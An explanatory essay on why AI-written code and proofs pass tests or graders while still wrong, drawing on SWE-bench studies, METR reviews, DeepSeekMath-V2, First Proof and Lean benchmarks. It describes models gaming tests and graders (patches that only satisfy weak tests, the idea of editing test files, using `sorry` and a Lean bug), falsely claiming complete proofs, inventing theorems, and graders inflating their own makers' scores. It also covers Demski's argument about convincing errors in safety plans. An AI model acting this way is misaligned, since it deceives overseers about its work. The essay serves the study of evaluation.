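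Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999. Its author had left out a pair of brackets, so a rule meant for 30-day months applied to every month. None of the original tests included a valid date on the 31st. If a new test had included one, with that solution's output as the expected answer, a correct program would have failed it.

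### Accepted fixes that turned out to be wrong

SWE-bench uses real software instead of small exercises. Each task gives a model an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature, from one of 12 Python projects. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote or changed when they fixed the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after 93 developers screened out tasks with unfair tests.

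Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined all 877 patches that SWE-bench had accepted from three leading tools of the time. They first ran each project's other tests, which the benchmark leaves out, and found that 7.8% of the accepted patches were wrong.

Next, they had a language model write tests designed to pass with the developers' fix and fail with the tool's patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do where the two versions differed.

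From these results they estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If the sample is typical, these make up about a fifth of all accepted patches, so the true share of wrong patches could be much higher.

| Fault | Example | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks something that used to work | Turning off a safety check to stop a false alarm | 11 |
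| Fixes only part of the problem | A setting that should accept fractions still fails on some of them | 6 |
| Adds a harmful change that the fix didn't need | A repeated line puts duplicate items in a list | 3 |
| Contains a plain coding error | The code refers to a type of error that it never defined | 2 |

The safety check in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, blocks points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected how the check identifies imaginary numbers. The tool's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which allowed imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. The benchmark's tests missed this error because they didn't try an imaginary point with evaluation off.

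Patches that differed from the developers' fix were more likely to contain an extra change (27%) than to lack a necessary one (5%). Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 definite errors. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of those 22 errors.

### What maintainers would accept

Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the official version. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

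METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points lower before it.

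The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are errors in what the program does. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing patches didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only stylistic faults. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

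METR's "about half" is therefore not an error rate, and it doesn't contradict the 11% that Wang and colleagues found by looking only at behaviour. Style probably explains much of the difference. Maintainers also know requirements that an issue leaves out, so they may have rejected patches of the kind that Wang and colleagues couldn't decide on.

Many of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. Even when METR counted a patch as a pass if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were only about half as high as the scores from the tests.

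The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The tests' mistakes on this benchmark are therefore mostly false passes, whereas rule-based checkers for maths mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work, but its tasks were much larger. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in this study.

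### What developers report

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, probably 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", though published figures differ. Stack Overflow's post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 45% for that complaint and 66% for extra time spent fixing such code. ADTmag, quoting the survey's AI section, reverses the two figures, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* also gives 66% for "almost right". The post calls nearly right code the number-one frustration, which fits 66% better than 45%, so Stack Overflow probably swapped the figures there.

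Stack Overflow (2026) asked about trust differently, so its results can't show whether the problem has shrunk. Only 6.6% of respondents trust AI output for many tasks, including important decisions. 48% trust it when they can easily verify it, but nearly right code is hard to verify.

Two other surveys suggest the complaint persists. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 61% of more than 1,100 developers told Sonar that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Only 48% always checked AI code before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in the result. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed 28,945 developers later in the year. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 58% spend more time reviewing AI output and 42% spend more time correcting or rewriting it, although 76% of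 regular users say they code faster.

### Tests as a reward

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on code, a program usually earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Any fault that the tests miss then earns full marks. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem. Two are correct, three are wrong only on an input that the suite leaves out, and three fail a basic test. With the group formula used for maths questions, the advantages are:

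| Programs | With the original suite | With a test for the missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 wrong on the missing input | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 3 that fail a basic test | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The original suite reinforces the near misses as strongly as the correct programs, and there are more of them. Once all eight programs pass, nothing pushes the model to fix the remaining fault. One extra test reverses the sign for the near misses. (In the case of human approval, a reward based on two simple tests per problem also produced code that misled the people who checked it.)

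Older programs for automatic bug repair, which searched for any change that made the tests pass, had a cruder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed were correct. Another study from that year found that most such patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug, which passes if no test checks that the feature still works.

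### Gaps in coverage and cheating

A program can also pass its tests by cheating. The list function could check for the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] and return the stored answer [2, 3, 4], without comparing the two lists to each other. A coding agent with access to the test files could edit them so that they always pass.

ChatGPT's function does neither. It is written to solve the whole problem and gets most small cases right. The wrong patches on SWE-bench also mostly look like unintentional gaps, because the tools couldn't see the tests while they worked. The repair programs that deleted features are harder to classify. Their patches could look just like deliberate shortcuts, although the programs had no intent to deceive. The SymPy patch is also hard to classify, because the code alone doesn't show whether the tool misdiagnosed the bug or just suppressed the error message.

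The right remedy depends on why the code is wrong. A program that has memorized the expected outputs will fail on almost any new input, while an unintentional bug may take hundreds of inputs to find. Adding tests won't help if the agent can edit them, so they have to run somewhere it can't reach.

Hidden tests, which the model never sees, prevent it from copying expected outputs. Wang and colleagues cite evidence from bug repair that hidden tests also help identify wrong patches. But SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the tools, and about one accepted patch in nine was still wrong. Hiding a weak test doesn't make it stricter, and if its result is used as a reward, training will still reinforce wrong code that passes it.

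### Finding the missing tests

Branch coverage, a common measure of a test suite, is the share of branches in the code that the tests run, where a branch is one of the possible paths at a decision. It is of little use for the list function, which has no decisions. A single test runs every line of the function and still misses the fault.

Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, and puts one small bug in each, for example by changing < to ≤. If the tests pass on a mutant, they have missed its bug. A correct version of the list function would return the sorted numbers directly. A mutant that leaves out the sorting passes all three tests in the first table, so the tester needs to add one that depends on order, such as [6, 8, 1].

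Liu and colleagues compared these measures by using each one to pick a small set of tests from their large suite. They also tried picking tests that caught wrong programs written by other models. The published scores imply these counts of wrong programs caught, beyond those that the original HumanEval tests had already rejected:

| Tests chosen to | Tests per problem | GPT-4 programs caught | ChatGPT programs caught |
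|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same branch coverage | 11 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Catch the same mutants | 11 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 16 |
| Catch other models' wrong programs | 14 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 16 |
| Do all three | 16 | 17 of 20 | 13 of 16 |

For choosing tests, mutants (copies of a correct program with small bugs added) were about twice as useful as code coverage. Real mistakes made by models were by far the best guide, apparently because different models tend to go wrong on the same inputs. Sixteen well-chosen tests caught most of the errors that 764 tests caught, which would help in training, where the tests have to run on every attempt. However, the comparison didn't include training a model on the chosen tests, and a model that learned to pass them might start to make different mistakes.

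Generating tests for large projects is harder. Wang and colleagues tried two existing test generators on 133 SWE-bench patches, and neither produced a test that distinguished a tool's patch from the developers' fix. One crashed on most of the patches, and the other often couldn't set up the software it was supposed to test. Their method, which gives a language model both patches and the code that calls the changed functions, produced such a test for 56 of the patches.

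All these comparisons need a reference program, and they treat every detail of it as a requirement, which would be risky in a reward. Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix and found that only 22 were definitely wrong. A reward that rejected all 77 would penalize some acceptable solutions for differing from the fix on details the issue didn't specify.

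### Writing down what the program should do

A formal specification states the requirements in precise logical terms and needs no reference program. The list function needs two conditions:

- each number in the output is larger than the one before it
- a number is in the output exactly when it is in both input lists

A program can check these conditions on any number of random inputs, and the output [8, 1, 6] fails the first one. A proof written with a proof assistant could show that they hold for all inputs. But if the author forgets to include the first condition, the faulty function meets the specification.

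Liu and colleagues call formal verification the ideal but consider a verifier for arbitrary programs too difficult to build. Instead, they wrote limited specifications for 83 of the 164 HumanEval problems. These state the conditions a valid input must meet, such as n > 0, so that no program would fail on an input it was never supposed to handle.

Often nobody has written down the requirements for real software. One SWE-bench issue reports that Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashes when it saves certain figures. A tool's patch stops the crash, but a reloaded figure no longer has its canvas, the object that displays it. The developers' patch keeps the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas, so Wang and colleagues couldn't say whether the tool's patch was wrong.

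## Written proofs graded step by step

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so a faulty proof can end with the same line as a correct one. A grader can't judge a proof by matching its last line against a stored answer, and has to read the steps.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and had people grade the proofs step by step. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, and each model tried each problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or in the final selection for one. Two of them independently marked each proof out of 7.

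The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models each averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. Yet leading models of the time did about as well as top human competitors in contests graded only on the final answer.

The judges recorded the first fault in each proof. Flawed logic was the most common. Models also often called a crucial step trivial, or checked a few small cases and then claimed the rule held for every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up references, including one to a paper with an emoji in its title. Training on final answers also caused errors. Another model, QwQ, correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was "all even numbers", but gave its answer as 2 because it treated the answer as a single number to put in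 a box.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models claimed success in all but two attempts, in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

### A proof that looks sound

Problem 2 is about a polynomial P with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every divisor of P of a certain degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants had to prove that P has a root that isn't real.

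Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to show that if all the roots were real, some divisor of degree k would have no zero coefficient. It fixed k − 1 of the roots and compared two candidates for the last one. It correctly showed, by subtracting one equation from the other, that if both candidates make the same coefficient zero, then the smaller polynomial built from the k − 1 fixed roots also has a zero coefficient. The model then wrote that "continuing this logic" would make all the smaller polynomial's coefficients zero, which is impossible because the leading coefficient is 1. It concluded that one of the candidates must work.

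As Petrov and colleagues point out, the model had proved something about one coefficient and then asserted it for all of them. There is another gap, because the two candidates can fail at different coefficients. Suppose P has the roots 3, 6, −9 and −2, k is 3, and the given roots are 3 and 6. The two candidates produce

(x − 3)(x − 6)(x + 9) = x³ − 63x + 162

(x − 3)(x − 6)(x + 2) = x³ − 7x² + 36

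The first candidate has no x² term and the second has no x term, so neither works. The theorem still holds, since the roots 3, −9 and −2 give x³ + 8x² − 15x − 54, which has no missing terms. But a correct proof has to compare enough divisors that two of them must lack the same term, and then show separately why that can't happen.

The proof looks sound because all the algebra is right and the conclusion is true. The false step contains no formula to check, only a phrase that normally introduces a routine repetition of an earlier argument.

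### Model graders that gave too many marks

Petrov and colleagues also tried, with poor results, to replace the human judges with models, which received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. The judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as generous. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the judges', but they favoured models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini. According to the published scores, o4-mini gave the four OpenAI models an average of 8.5 points more than the judges did, and the other seven models 2.8 more.

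Models have improved a lot since then. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could prove most of a set of unpublished research problems. Developers have published few details of how they trained such models, but DeepSeek has fully described one method, which depends on a much better grader.

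### From labelled steps to whole proofs

Step grading began with questions that have a final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as right, wrong or neutral. They then trained a grader to predict the labels, and scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being right. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. When the grader picked the best of many solutions to each problem, 78% of its picks had the right final answer, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers.

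A proof can also fail because a step is missing, and no label on the existing steps would record that. The grader that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore reads the whole proof, lists any faults and gives one of three marks:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

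The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. They then trained the grader by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − |grader's mark − expert's mark|

This gives the grader partial credit for marks that are close but wrong. As with the distance loss in multiplication, an unsure grader can score best by giving the middle mark, even when that mark is the least likely to be right.

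The researchers were more worried that a grader could give a flawed proof the right mark for a fault that doesn't exist, because the reward depends only on the mark. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the mark. It scores each analysis 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers multiply the grader's reward by that score, so a correct mark supported by an invented fault can receive no reward.

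With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured the quality, so part of the gain may come from the grader learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

### Rewarding a writer for admitting faults

The grader's mark then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. At first the writer was a bad judge of its own work. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for honest marking:

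reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × (1 − |writer's own mark − proof's mark|) × quality of the self-assessment

The meta-verifier's standard determines the quality. These are the highest rewards a writer can get in different cases:

| Grader's mark for the proof | Writer's own mark | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
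| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fatal error earns something and hiding it earns nothing. The best strategy is to find the faults and repair them before finishing.

The reward favors honest self-grading only up to a point, though. A model that estimates a 60% chance that its proof is complete and a 40% chance that it is worthless still gets a higher expected reward by giving itself full marks. The reward discourages claims that are probably false, but a reader of proofs would want a much stricter threshold, like those that larger penalties set for unknown dates.

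The half mark also reinforces near misses when no proof in a group is complete, which is useful early in training, as with partial credit on maths questions. Here the writer also learns which of its proofs are unfinished, so it can keep working on them.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. For each new proof, the grader wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got full marks. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking altogether.

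### What revision added, and the competition results

On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the proofs got substantially better as the researchers allowed more rounds of self-assessment and revision, up to eight. They also ran 32 separate attempts at each problem and had the proof-writing model choose the best by its own marks. The chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt, so the marks did help identify better proofs. However, all these scores came from the team's own grader, so they don't reflect any faults the grader fails to detect.

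Mathematicians graded the model's competition proofs. To produce them, the model first wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses checking each proof. In every round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote one revised proof from each pair, 512 in all. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

| Competition | Fully solved | Share of points |
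|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12, and the other with minor errors | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. All three contests took place before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of the solutions. More important for near misses, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. Few of the models that Petrov and colleagues tested eight months earlier had identified any faults in theirs.

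### Faults that the writer and the grader both miss

In these tests, the same model wrote and checked the proofs. Repeated checks help with faults that the model sometimes detects. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is 0.8⁶⁴, or less than one in a million. But if the model has learned a theorem incorrectly, it can make the mistake in a proof and approve it in every check.

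The meta-verifier can't catch faults that the grader overlooks, because it examines only the faults the grader reports. The automatic marking makes this worse, because it gives full marks to any proof in which no analysis finds a real fault, and that proof becomes a training example.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an invalid proof by Aletheia, a Google system, with a well-hidden fatal error about "multiplicity". A grader based on GPT-5.4 has trouble refuting it, because counterexamples are hard to find online and the model can't supply any. The grader may also reject the proof for a bad reason, objecting to an assumption specialists take for granted. To test whether the grader could find the real error, the researchers cut out a second proof that depended on the first and stated the assumption explicitly. They could prepare the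 proof this way only because they already knew where the error was.

One remedy is to use graders from different companies, though their mistakes may still overlap. On the contract questions with redefined words, DeepSeek's model missed most of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that the citations in AI-written proofs resemble each other nearly twice as much as they resemble those in human proofs, and that this holds across models. The paper didn't test graders, but models that rely on the same results could well share misconceptions about them. The safest check is still an expert who has solved the problem independently.

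### Unpublished research problems

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, provides such experts. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which contains ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but kept the solutions off the internet, so a model couldn't look them up.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two of the ten problems in the team's own tests. Companies with unreleased models did better. OpenAI's chief scientist first listed six proofs as probably correct, including one for problem 2, a question in representation theory. After reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI concluded that the proof of problem 2 was wrong, which left five. Its staff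 had given the model limited help, such as suggesting strategies to retry and choosing the best of several attempts. Google's Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one.

The rest was hard to sort through. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Models would cite a theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

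For the second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A proof with an error counted as needing only "minor revisions" if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix the error and that nobody would have to check the fix. Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call models many times to solve a problem and check the work.

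| System | Main model | Flawless or minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because of a technical failure, and technical faults also disrupted Momus. The referees often found that solutions covered the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

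Among the rejected proofs, GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5 came closest to a near miss. The question was whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run equilibrium. The model gave what it called a complete proof that it can't. The proof cited a theorem as guaranteeing a property everywhere, when the theorem guarantees it only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

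On problem 4, the same model cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such result.

Problem 3 is an example of two systems making the same mistake. GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, which uses the same model, relied on what look like the same two lemmas about sums of random variables. Neither lemma seems to appear in the sources they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's versions. The harness's attempt cost $637, compared with $16 for the model alone. ProofCouncil, which also calls models from Google and Anthropic, avoided the false lemmas and proved a correct partial result. One problem isn't enough to show that the mixture of models was the reason.

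For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting one. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 7 of 10 problems right for $36 and ProofCouncil got 9 right for $1,888. ProofCouncil now used GPT-6 Astra together with models from Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Its advantage over Astra alone could come from the other companies' models or from more computation.

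*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a scoring scale of −1 to 1, with zero for no submission. The systems responded very differently to the penalty. Anthropic's system, Siege, avoided some wrong answers by declining five of the ten problems, but only three of its five submissions were right. Every submission from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

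### Do models prefer convincing to correct?

In February 2025, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski described much the same faults in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. When Demski asked models to solve a technical problem, they gave plausible-looking answers that assumed, in one of the steps, the claim they were supposed to prove. GPT-5.5 Pro's invented theorem is a later example.

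Demski found the pattern puzzling. A model that has read many proofs should have learned to write valid steps, so on a hard problem it should write a series of them and fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, models reached the conclusion by means of a false step. Newer models also hid the false step better. Claude 3.5 was the first whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in o1's proofs took longer to find. Demski concluded that models strongly prefer being convincing to being correct when the two conflict. (The experiments on human approval suggest one way that training could produce such a preference.)

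The essay is mainly about using AI for safety research, and it builds on an argument by John Wentworth. Suppose a lab asks an AI for a way to keep a far more capable successor under control. The AI produces a plan that looks fine at first glance but contains an error. The lab can't test the plan on a superintelligence without taking the risk the plan is meant to remove. The lab believes the problem is solved, builds the successor and finds out too late that it was wrong.

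One commenter replied that "AI that produces slop" is almost a synonym for "AI that doesn't work very well". If such a system has bad ideas about safety, it should have equally bad ideas about building a more powerful AI. The commenter also thought it hardly matters whether the AI gives a convincing wrong answer or says "I don't know", because people will build the more powerful system anyway.

Demski answered that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A lab can quickly test whether a change makes a model better now, and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects are much harder to check, so a change that seems to work but causes harm later can survive. An AI could therefore be good enough to speed up development and still give bad advice about its dangers. Demski also said that "I don't know" would be much better than a convincing error, but accepted that this depends on labs caring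 whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed.

Commenters also raised the practical objection that Demski's proposal, for safety researchers to work on making models reason more soundly and to share the results, would speed up AI development in general. Demski agreed that it probably would. The essay's case depends on the judgement that labs are racing ahead anyway, and that fewer mistakes are worth the extra speed.

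Part of the essay is out of date. Demski considered the models of early 2025 worse than useless for new proofs and called reasoning models a move in the wrong direction, but reasoning models have since solved research problems that took specialists weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, and describes repairs on that scale as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

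The claim that convincing errors are a separate problem from weakness holds up better. GPT-5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil both failed problem 4 of First Proof's second batch, so they were equally weak by the number of problems solved. But ProofCouncil's answer included a clear statement that it hadn't proved the main result, and the referees found real progress in it. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer was presented as a finished proof and included a theorem the model had invented. A researcher could build on ProofCouncil's answer, but GPT-5.5 Pro's would mislead anyone who didn't look up the reference. Some of this may be due to OpenAI's prompt, which instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof. If so, the fault is easier to fix than Demski feared, though it is still a different problem from being bad at mathematics.

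Nobody has tested the larger claim about safety research in this way. The progress since 2025 has been in mathematics, where specialists agree on what a proof is and 30 of them could review 39 solutions in a few days. DeepSeek trained its grader on verdicts of that kind. Demski's account also predicts that AI will do well where good feedback exists, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about plans that nobody can check. As a fallback for proofs, Demski suggests asking the model for a version that a program can verify and counting the attempt as a failure if the model can't provide one. This requires a precise statement of what to prove, which Demski doesn't think anyone has for the hardest parts of AI safety.

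## Machine-checked proofs and misstated theorems

A model that writes its proof in Lean can't call a hard step trivial or appeal to "standard arguments", because Lean needs every step. This short proof shows that adding a natural number to itself always gives an even number:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exists n
  omega
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number n, there is a number k for which n + n = 2k. The second line sets k to n, which leaves n + n = 2n to prove. A tactic is a command that builds part of a proof, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, proves this equation. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks the finished proof and normally rejects any false step a faulty tactic produces.

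If the second line were `exists n + 1`, `omega` would have to prove n + n = 2(n + 1). No number satisfies this, so Lean stops with an error. The proposed value is off by only one, but the kernel has no verdict between accepting and rejecting. It would also reject the claim that n < 2n for every natural number, which fails only at 0. (Lean counts 0 as a natural number.)

A rejected proof may still contain the right mathematics. For *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, experts examined failed proofs in which the model's reasoning in ordinary language was correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 misused Lean's syntax or types in 36 of 39 such proofs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 70 of 71. The models also often cited theorems that don't exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

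### Training on proofs that Lean accepts

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses the result of Lean's proof check as its reward. It needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia's 2025 announcement of the research article in *Nature* gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, or about 80 per problem if they all came from the same million.

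A wrong translation does little harm at this stage. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and it can learn from a valid proof or disproof even if the statement doesn't match the original problem.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the search. The network first learned to predict the next tactic from proofs that people had written. The system then builds a tree in which each node is a list of what remains to be proved and each branch is a tactic. For example, to prove that x² = 4 exactly when x is 2 or −2, one tactic splits the claim into its two directions, and the system has to prove both. It works first on the subgoal it rates as hardest, because the proof isn't finished until the longest branch is. (The lectures give the network 30 billion parameters, but DeepMind's own *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems in Lean, gives 3 billion,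 so the lectures are probably off by a factor of ten.)

Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data. As with maths questions graded by their answers, a hard problem gives no signal if every attempt fails. AlphaProof therefore generates variations of the problem and trains on those. If the claim is about all n, a variation might cover only even n, or add a helpful assumption. During the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof kept training on such variations until it found full solutions.

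People translated the six contest problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while contestants had nine hours in total.

A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, has a general language model write the Lean code and feeds Lean's error messages into the next attempt. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, it solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler version, with only the language model and the error messages, also solved all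 nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers tried this version after they already knew that those nine could be solved.

The error messages seem to account for much of this success. *Formal Conjectures* tested models on 100 statements, half of them research problems that people had already solved:

| Model | One attempt without Lean | Several rounds with Lean |
|---|---|---|
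| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

Part of the gain comes from having more than one try. But an error message also identifies the step that failed, which a reward of 0 doesn't, so a model can repair a nearly correct proof instead of starting again.

### Loopholes around the kernel

Training a model on whether Lean accepts its proofs also rewards any trick that gets a statement accepted without a proof. Before Lean 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could report success even though the kernel had never checked the result. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's supposed proofs relied on this bug. A model can also use `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean treats the unproved statement as an axiom, so the model can cite it as if it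 were a theorem.

Lean's developers have fixed the `apply?` bug and released Comparator, a separate program that rechecks a proof and allows only a conservative set of axioms. Developers can fix such loopholes one by one because they are software faults, but no proof checker can check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove.

### How a careless statement becomes false or trivial

In Lean, 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because the result has to be a natural number too. Division by zero also gives 0. Lean requires these operations to return a value for every input, and 0 is a convenient choice. Someone who writes a statement without thinking of this can change its answer:

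| Question | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Is (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b? | Yes | No, because (3 − 5) + 5 = 5 |
| Is there a natural number n with n − 10 = 2n? | No, only −10 works | Yes, because 0 − 10 = 0 = 2 × 0 |
| Is there a real number x with 1/x = 0? | No | Yes, because 1/0 = 0 |

No model can prove the first claim as written. The other two have one-line proofs, which the kernel accepts because they correctly prove what the code states. The first claim can be fixed by treating a and b as integers or requiring b ≤ a, the second by requiring n ≥ 10, and the third by requiring x ≠ 0.

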